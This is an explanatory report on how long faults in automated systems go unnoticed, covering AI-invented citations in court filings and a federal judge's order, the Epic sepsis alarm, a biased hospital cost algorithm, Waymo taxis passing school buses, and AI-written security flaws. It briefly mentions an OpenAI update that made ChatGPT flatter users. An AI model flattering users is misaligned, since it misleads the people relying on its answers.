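The list grew nearly fifteenfold in sixteen months, but the pace stopped rising in 2026. These figures count decisions by when Charlotin found them, not when courts made them. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 526 American cases decided in 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026. Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) cites a legal scholar's research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about a familiar problem. Recent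 decisions may also be slow to reach the researchers who count them.

By late October, the barrister Lee (2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister built an argument on a ruling that an AI tool had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The counts differ partly because Lee includes suspected cases.

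People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's list, and lawyers for 587. By Vaquill's count, the entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of October. The courts usually do not establish which tool was responsible, and 466 of the 587 entries with lawyers list it as "implied" or "unidentified". The tool named most often is ChatGPT, but some 30 to 40 entries mention products sold specifically to lawyers.

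A court can deal with a false citation without knowing what produced it, so in most of these cases nobody fully traces the cause. Courts penalize the people who filed the documents, but the company behind the model may never hear of the error, and the fault in the model remains.

Deleting a false citation also does not undo its effect on the argument. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, one side removed the invented cases but kept the statements of law they had supported. In December 2025, the Oregon court held that this did not correct the error and called it a cover-up. The monetary awards in that case came to $110,204, the largest Vaquill found against a lawyer's side in the United States. The median is $3,000. In science, too, an author who deletes an invented reference may leave in the sentence that depended on it.

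### False citations in judges' own orders

Lawyers cite judges' rulings as law but seldom treat an opponent's brief that way, so an invention in a ruling can do more damage. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricted diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reported that his order named 11 plaintiffs and two defendants who had never been parties to the case. The order also quoted words that the law did not contain.

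Wingate replaced the order. Smith (2025), in *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI*, reported on 4 August that Wingate had refused to explain the mistakes, ruling that he had no duty to. After an inquiry by Senator Chuck Grassley, Wingate later acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool to write a draft and that the court had filed it by mistake.

The corrected order still cited a case that does not exist. According to the appeal court's opinion, quoted in *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a conservative commentator's post on Hot Air, this citation came to light only during oral argument on appeal. By then Wingate had issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order by reference, including the false citation. On 22 October 2026 the appeal court cancelled the injunction and sent the case to another judge.

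The errors in the first order came to light within about two weeks, as in the Mata case, but the error left in the second order may have lasted as long as 15 months. Anyone involved in the lawsuit would notice the wrong plaintiffs, while a false citation looks real until someone looks it up. Mississippi's lawyers had good reason to attack the order, but few lawyers expect to need to check whether the cases a judge cites exist.

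The panel based its decision on both the invented material and Wingate's legal analysis, to which it objected strongly. Wingate had maintained that the errors were clerical and had not affected his reasoning. A state judge in Oklahoma has also acknowledged using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order that cited two nonexistent cases, according to *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the international law firm Dechert.

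### Why opponents find errors that reviewers miss

Avianca was paying its lawyers to defend it, and each false citation they exposed weakened the case against it. The lawyers had a single submission to check and a deadline for answering it. Mata's argument that he had not sued too late depended on the citations. Once they objected, a judge could demand copies of the rulings, threaten to dismiss the case and fine the people responsible.

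A peer reviewer is usually unpaid and has to judge whether the research is sound. Looking up every title in a manuscript with perhaps 50 references would take an hour or two and would rarely change that judgement. Many references support only background statements, so a paper may read just as well with one false title. An invented reference therefore probably does less harm in an average paper than in a legal brief, where it can decide the outcome.

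An invented reference is even less likely to be caught after publication. Suppose each reader of a paper has a one in 1,000 chance of looking up the reference, and each reader who fails to find it has a one in five chance of telling the journal. The chance that the journal hears of the problem is about 4% with 200 readers and 63% with 5,000. Most papers have too few readers to make a complaint likely. If opposing lawyers checked nine filings in ten, they would catch most false citations at their first use. These probabilities are made up, but they illustrate why the same mistake can last two weeks in a lawsuit and years in a journal.

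Adversarial checking can miss invented citations when both sides lack lawyers, one side does not respond, or a case settles early. It also covers only one filing at a time. Avianca's lawyers protected their own client by objecting in March 2023, but this did not stop other litigants from asking the same chatbot for cases.

### What the court records leave out

Charlotin lists only decisions in which a court dealt with AI use in more than a passing remark. He excludes mere allegations and says the list does not cover all false citations. It would miss a case in which a lawyer quietly withdrew a bad citation after a call from the other side, or one in which the judge relied on an invented ruling without noticing. Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many filings written with AI have gone unchallenged.

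The list therefore cannot show how common invented citations are, or how long the average one goes undetected. Delays can be calculated only for citations that were discovered, so the typical delay looks shorter than it is. Growth in the list may reflect more false citations, more checking, or more judges willing to name AI as the cause.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because in that case researchers should by now have found many more old cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a reasonable objection, but a judge in 2023 who could not find a cited case might have blamed sloppy work and never mentioned AI. Such a decision would not qualify for the list however carefully anyone searched.

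Researchers could measure the true rate of invented citations in court filings as Zhao's team did for papers. They would draw a random sample of filings from before and after the launch of ChatGPT, look up every citation and compare the share that cannot be found. The sample would include filings that nobody challenged, which are missing from every count of court cases so far.

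## A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals before outside testing

Nobody in a hospital gains from checking its software's warnings the way opposing lawyers in a lawsuit gain from exposing a false citation. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, came into use in 2017 and had spread to hundreds of American hospitals by June 2021, when researchers published the first large independent test. They reported that the model missed two-thirds of cases.

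Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses.

### How the model reached hospitals

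Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Its sepsis model runs inside that software. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from data in the patient's record, such as age, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

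The first version was a logistic regression, which gives each item in the record a fixed weight and adds up the results. Epic set the weights using data from patients at three health systems, covering 405,000 hospital visits according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Every customer received the same weights, so any weakness in them became a shared error.

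Hospitals could adopt the model with little effort because it came with software they already had. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) dates its release to 2018, but it was running before then in Colorado, where a regional health system obtained a licence in 2017. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) studied its scores in five hospitals there from 1 June 2017 in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*. By 2021 Epic counted 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

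### The Michigan test

The independent test appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Using a definition close to the one federal agencies use, they found sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

Their main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team measured 0.63. MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified 63% of patients correctly, but the AUC measures how well the model ranks pairs of patients, and the share it classifies correctly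 also depends on the threshold.

At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%. Of those patients, 843 had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model raised no alert for the other 1,709 patients with sepsis. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients it did flag. The alert could have made a difference for the remaining 183, or about one in 38 flagged stays.

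Epic objected that the hospital had set its threshold too low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Michigan's threshold was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The two sides differed mainly over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

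Some evidence favours the model. Cull and colleagues compared one health system's patients before and after it introduced the alert, and found that the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider that result prone to bias because it relied on billing codes and because staff looking for sepsis also find milder cases. Later evidence on accuracy supports the Michigan findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, though results differed greatly between hospitals.

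### Scores that rose after doctors had acted

The Colorado study, published in February 2019, contained an early sign of trouble 28 months before the Michigan test. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, measured an AUC of 0.73 against billing codes and called the model moderately accurate. But the score reached their threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The researchers thought the delay might be partly because the model did not run in emergency departments.

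In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing matters. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
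| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before the first related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs include some of those orders, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Before any such order, it ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Some of this drop in performance would occur with any model, since the record holds less information early in a stay. Doctors also sometimes order lactate tests or fluids without suspecting sepsis. Even so, the model failed in the early period, when a tool sold as an early warning needs to work.

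### Why one hospital could hardly notice

Sepsis is uncommon on most wards. At Michigan's rates, a ward that admits 20 patients a week would have between one and two cases of sepsis and three or four alerts a week, with a correct alert about once every two weeks. Most of the alerts would be false, which staff expect from any warning system. In MedCity News, a clinician described false sepsis warnings two or three times a day. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. Missed cases are even harder to notice, because a doctor who finds sepsis without an alert has little reason to ask why none came.

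A tally of how many sepsis cases the tool flagged would have exposed the problem quickly. By Lorden's formula, about 50 cases are enough to distinguish a tool that flags a third of them from one that flags 60%, and Michigan had that many in a week. But a tally requires agreement about who had sepsis, and doctors disagree. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. A doctor who thinks an alert was wrong may be using a different definition.

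Alerts also change treatment. If a doctor responds to one with antibiotics and the patient recovers, the patient may have had early sepsis that the drugs stopped, or may never have had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most used in research, doctors' orders for a culture and antibiotics are the evidence of a suspected infection. An alert that prompts both orders can therefore help create the sepsis case that appears to confirm it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results for the revised model, though the rate of sepsis at their hospitals did not change after the model went live.

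Each hospital could judge the model only by its own patients and Epic's information sheet. The Michigan team complained of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Results from other hospitals would have helped, because they varied so much. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 visits at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, more cancer and more illnesses at once. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A hospital with a high AUC had little reason to complain, while one with a low AUC could attribute it to having unusually sick patients.

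### From first use to correction

| Date | Step | Months since first known use |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | The model produces scores in five Colorado hospitals | 0 |
| February 2019 | Bennett and colleagues publish a first test, with an Epic co-author | 20 |
| June 2021 | The Michigan team publishes the first large independent test | 48 |
| November 2022 | Epic releases version 2 | 65 |
| August 2025 | More than 100 organisations still use version 1 | 98 |

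The detection delay was four years, or about three counting from the 2018 release. Finding the cause took little extra time, because the Michigan team identified the billing codes and the late onset times when it published its results. Epic released a revised model 17 months later. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that Sepsis-3, which the revision uses, did not exist when it developed the first model. Doctors published Sepsis-3 in February 2016, after Epic had developed that model but more than a year before the Colorado hospitals started using it.

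The new version did not replace the old one automatically, because each hospital has to decide whether to switch. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because it ran every copy of ChatGPT. To switch, a hospital must match the new model's inputs to its own records and train it on its own past patients. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, used about 250,000 visits for this. In May 2025, two and a half years after the release, 125 organisations were still on version 1 and 78 were on version 2, according to figures that Epic gave Dutta and colleagues. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2.

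Nobody has counted the false alerts in all these hospitals. If the 170 customers in 2021 averaged half as many patients as Michigan and had the same alert rates, they received roughly 600,000 false alerts a year. The model harmed the patients it missed only if staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance, and none of these studies measured how often that happened.

### How the revised model performs

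Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, where it ranked patients better than version 1 at every site. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had measured. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The model's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign.

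False alerts remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. To catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours, staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The test left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

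Dutta and colleagues tested the model at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of its alerts were correct. In the 2021 Michigan test, the model flagged a similar share of patients and a similar share of its alerts were correct, but it caught only 33% of sepsis cases. The comparison is rough because the patients and definitions differ. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition on which the hospital had trained the model, and 0.85 for a definition used in public health. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the Sepsis-3 AUC to 0.75.

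The model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint, gives version 2 an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once, by their highest score, and 0.62 when each score counts separately. The second figure better reflects a nurse's experience, because the nurse has to act on the current score without knowing whether it will turn out to be the highest.

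Neither of the large studies measured whether fewer patients died. A prospective study at several hospitals did report lower mortality with a rival system from Johns Hopkins University, whose developers worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Billing codes were a convenient substitute for a diagnosis of sepsis. A similar substitute caused a fault in another widely used hospital algorithm, which selects patients with complex illnesses for extra care, such as additional nurses and easier appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and that hospitals treated this prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

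Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Ranking patients by health instead would have raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black from 18% to 47%.

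No doctor could have seen this in a single patient, because each score was a reasonable forecast of that person's costs. Finding the fault required comparing thousands of scores with the patients' actual health. The researchers could make this comparison because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital. Outsiders rarely get such data for a commercial product. The scores dated from 2013 to 2015, but the finding was not published until October 2019. The developer confirmed the result on a national sample and, working with the researchers, found that predicting health together with cost reduced the bias by 84%.

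### Have the delays shortened?

The delay before outside testing has shortened only a little for the sepsis model. Version 2 came out in November 2022, and the first outside test at several health systems appeared 39 months later, in February 2026, compared with 48 months for version 1. The two delays are nearly equal if version 1's is counted from its 2018 release. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi published a smaller test of version 2 in a single emergency department.

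Hospitals that test the model themselves can have results long before a journal publishes them. Mass General Brigham had its results before any clinician acted on a score, so a serious fault there would have affected no patients. But its test ended in August 2024 and the paper did not appear until April 2026, while other hospitals had to choose a version in the meantime.

Problems with medical devices are better documented, because their makers need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the agency publishes recalls. Software like Epic's model has generally reached hospitals without it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices with AI that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them, most often for errors in diagnosis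 or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

A year is short compared with the sepsis model's four, but many of the devices had been on the market for only a few years, so faults that take longer to detect had not yet had time to surface. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, also found that nearly all the reports in the FDA's database concerned a handful of products. The rest may be safer, or their users may have no way to recognise an error. Users can easily report a scanner that fails to start, but, as with the sepsis alarm, they would have trouble noticing a program that overlooks one more tumour in every hundred scans.

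### Disclosure rules for predictive tools

A federal rule on predictive tools in records software lasted about two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies such software, adopted the rule in December 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, developers had to give certain users a description of each tool, often called a *model card*, covering its purpose, proper use, known risks and maintenance. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

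In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the requirement as part of a plan to reduce costs for software companies. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep it. ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts after public comments but went ahead with this one.

The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all disclosure requirements for predictive tools and the requirement that developers manage the tools' risks, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It takes effect on 28 December. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers are still bound by their contracts with hospitals, anti-discrimination law and, where it applies, FDA regulation.

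A model card would probably not have exposed the sepsis model's fault, since Epic's information sheet already gave the AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. But a card could have shown a careful buyer that this figure was based on billing codes and on onset times set by clinicians' actions. From the end of December, a hospital that wants those details will have to ask for them in its contract or test the tool on its own patients.

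## Driverless taxis that passed stopped school buses

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta in the autumn of 2025. The buses had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, so the taxis were plainly breaking a law that protects children crossing the road. Doctors often can't tell whether a sepsis alert was wrong, but this error was easy to recognize, and people noticed it within weeks. By mid-November Waymo had updated the software in every affected car. The taxis kept passing school buses, and a year later the American road-safety regulator was trying to find out why.

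### A taxi that moved out of the way

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a stopped school bus. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. A local television station aired a video of the incident that month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had very likely happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

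In its recall report, published by NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the error to a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to make room, which is right when a bus is about to pull out but not when children are getting off.

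All the cars in the recall ran the same driving software, so any of them, in any city, could misjudge the same situation. When a human driver misreads a stop arm, other drivers do not inherit the mistake. Waymo also owns the cars and updates them itself, so the August release reached the fleet as a step release.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, about a week after the release came into general use. One of its cars slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on, in what may have been the Atlanta incident. Waymo's monitoring picked up the event, but the company linked it to the fault only later. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and every car received it between 5 and 17 November. The process took eight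 weeks from the first known event to the last update. Finding the cause took at most about five of those weeks.

### What the bus cameras recorded

The best count of violations came from Austin's school district, not from Waymo. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software flags suspected violations, staff at the camera company discard the doubtful ones, and the district's police decide whether to send a citation to the car's registered owner, which for a Waymo taxi is Waymo.

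The cameras did not alert anyone automatically, and Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported that the district reviewed its footage only after the incident in Georgia. The search was easy once somebody knew what to look for, as was OpenAI's count of the word "goblin".

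The footage showed whether the stop arm was out and whether the car was moving, so it was clear when a car was in the wrong, even if no one was hurt. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers listed 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year in August, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a taxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

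The evidence from other cities is much weaker. Education Week (2026) reported that the Los Angeles school district had no documented violations around its buses, though Waymo operates there too. The taxis may have behaved better in Los Angeles, or fewer people may have been recording them.

The district could fine Waymo but could not require it to explain the violations. At $300 a citation, 24 violations would cost the company only $7,200. NHTSA has much more power. On 24 November its head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 3 December the agency sent a formal demand for records, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), backed by penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to comply.

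Waymo's safety board had decided on a recall the day before. The company filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing put the fault, its cause and the promised remedy on the public record, and NHTSA could later check the remedy against new incidents. The recall did not take any cars off the road, because Waymo had finished updating them 23 days before the filing.

### Violations after the fix

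On 5 November Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In its letter, the district objected that five of the 19 violations came after that date and concluded that the updates were not working. Those five violations were weak evidence, because the rollout had only begun on 5 November. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the latest of the 19 violations happened on 14 November. The last cars received the fix three days later, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software.

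The next violation came on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, when a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot, and the company spent four hours testing two of its cars. More violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 in all, five of them after the rollout was complete, FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported.

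Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin figures are inconclusive. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the expected number of violations in the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January is 12, and the probability of five or fewer is about 2%. But if about three of those weeks were school holidays, the expected number falls to 7.5 and the probability rises to 24%.

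A violation on 12 January had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The taxi stopped correctly for the bus, then sent a query to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker who advises cars from a distance, about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A software change that only stopped taxis from making way for buses would not have prevented this violation.

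Even before the fix, some of the violations probably had other causes. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault that led to the recall, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among them. In the Atlanta case, according to NewsNation, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its flashing lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. After the parking-lot test, Waymo said that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its engineers were also examining how well the cars recognise the signals.

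The cameras record every violation, whatever its cause, so they are good at revealing a problem but can't show how many faults are behind it. Waymo quickly identified one cause and sent a fix to the whole fleet in under two weeks. Violations with other causes continued, and they looked the same from outside the car.

This also limits what a rollback could have fixed. OpenAI restored an older model to undo an update that had made its model flatter users, and Waymo could perhaps have gone back to the software it used before August. That should have removed the fault Waymo described, but it would not have prevented a wrong answer from a remote assistant or removed any fault already in the older software.

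### The regulator's second investigation

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the recall update. It will also assess what caused those later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

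The incident rate may have fallen after the software fix, even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came later. The faulty release was in general use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period after the fix lasted up to a year. The fleet also grew, and a recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

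Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, the violations may have stopped about six months after the Atlanta incident and about four months after the fix that was supposed to end them. But the period since March includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it and the police act on the recording. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and its query was still open on 20 November.

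### Violations, miles and crashes

Waymo's strongest defence is its overall safety record. The company says its cars have about 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis, cited in Digital Trends' *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*, gives some support for a broader version of this claim. It found that Waymo's cars were in fewer crashes per mile across four cities, including Austin.

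The school-bus fault was also rare per mile driven. The fleet drove about 14 million miles between 25 September and 14 November, at NHTSA's estimated rate, so Waymo's 12 citations come to about one per 1.2 million miles, or one per 256 recalled cars. But most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus. The useful measure is the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the taxi drove past, and in December NHTSA demanded that Waymo report how often each car had encountered one.

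Human drivers often pass stopped school buses too. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 violations a year by all vehicles. If these are spread evenly over the school year, Waymo's 24 by mid-January were about one in 150 of the violations up to then. Its taxis did worse than the average driver if they made up fewer than one in 150 of the cars that met a stopped bus, but nobody has published their share of that traffic.

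Pickford conceded that 24 was "a small drop in the bucket", but added that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because its many cars meet far more buses than any one person does, and many people cited once may have been lucky afterwards. Still, a fine is meant to change the driver's behaviour. Waymo's cars all have the same driver, and the company already knew of the problem when it received each citation after the first.

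A good average crash rate can also hide a dangerous fault. Waymo reported that the recalled fault had caused no collisions, so it added nothing to the crash figures. Suppose one such violation in 1,000 injured a child (an invented figure). At 1.5 violations a week, the expected wait for the first injury in Austin would be about 13 years, and the crash statistics would look good until then. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. With five times as many violations, the expected wait would be less than three years.

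The taxis' average safety still matters in deciding what to do about the fault. If Waymo's taxis are much safer than human drivers overall, replacing them with human drivers could injure more people than the school-bus fault does. That would be a good argument against removing the taxis altogether, but a weaker one against keeping them away from school buses until the violations stop.

### Keeping the taxis off the road

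In its November 2025 letter, the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon. The pause would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause, even one nobody had found yet. Waymo refused, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The pause would have covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and Waymo's engineers had found and repaired a clear cause. But the fix had been in every car for less than three weeks, and a taxi had already passed a stopped school bus on 1 December.

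A year later, Waymo did pause part of its service over another recurring fault. In June 2026, it recalled its cars because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed (NHTSA, 2026), and it took an interim measure while it developed a remedy. In November, California barred the taxis from its freeways after repeated incidents in which they entered active construction zones. Waymo then halted freeway driving throughout the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 20 November, Waymo was still working on the remedy.

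## Security flaws in code written by AI

Waymo could update the software in all its taxis in under two weeks because it owned them. Nobody has that kind of control when AI models write the same security flaw into thousands of separate programs. A security flaw, or *vulnerability*, is a mistake that an attacker could use to steal data or take over a system. The owner of each program has to find the flaw, repair it and persuade users to install the repair. Finding it usually takes the longest, because the program normally works as expected until an attacker uses the flaw.

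### How much code AI writes

Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) cites a 2025 statement by the company that put the share at over 20%. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

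Both companies calculate their own percentages and sell AI models, so other firms may use far less AI-written code. The percentages don't measure how closely anyone read the code or how much code was produced in total, which may have grown because AI makes code easier to produce.

Outsiders struggle to measure how much code AI writes because AI-written code often carries no label. Liu and colleagues counted only *commits* (saved sets of changes) whose records name an AI tool, which misses anything a programmer pasted in from a chat window. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used software that recognises AI code by its style, and estimated that AI wrote between 25% and 45% of the files in 1,000 popular projects, depending on the programming language. But the detector was right only 72% of the time on test files. Its scores imply that it mistook about 29% of human-written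 files for AI's, so it would report a sizeable AI share even in a project with no AI-written code.

### How long flaws stay in code

The best baseline, from before the AI boom, is *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which studied 5,914 publicly registered vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser. The study used the history of the lines around each repair to estimate when the flaw entered the code. A single estimate could be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out in averages over large groups.

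Flaws lasted an average of 1,501 days, or about four years, from introduction to repair. Half lasted longer than 1,078 days. The average by project ranged from 758 days in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to 3,169 days in the network tool tcpdump.

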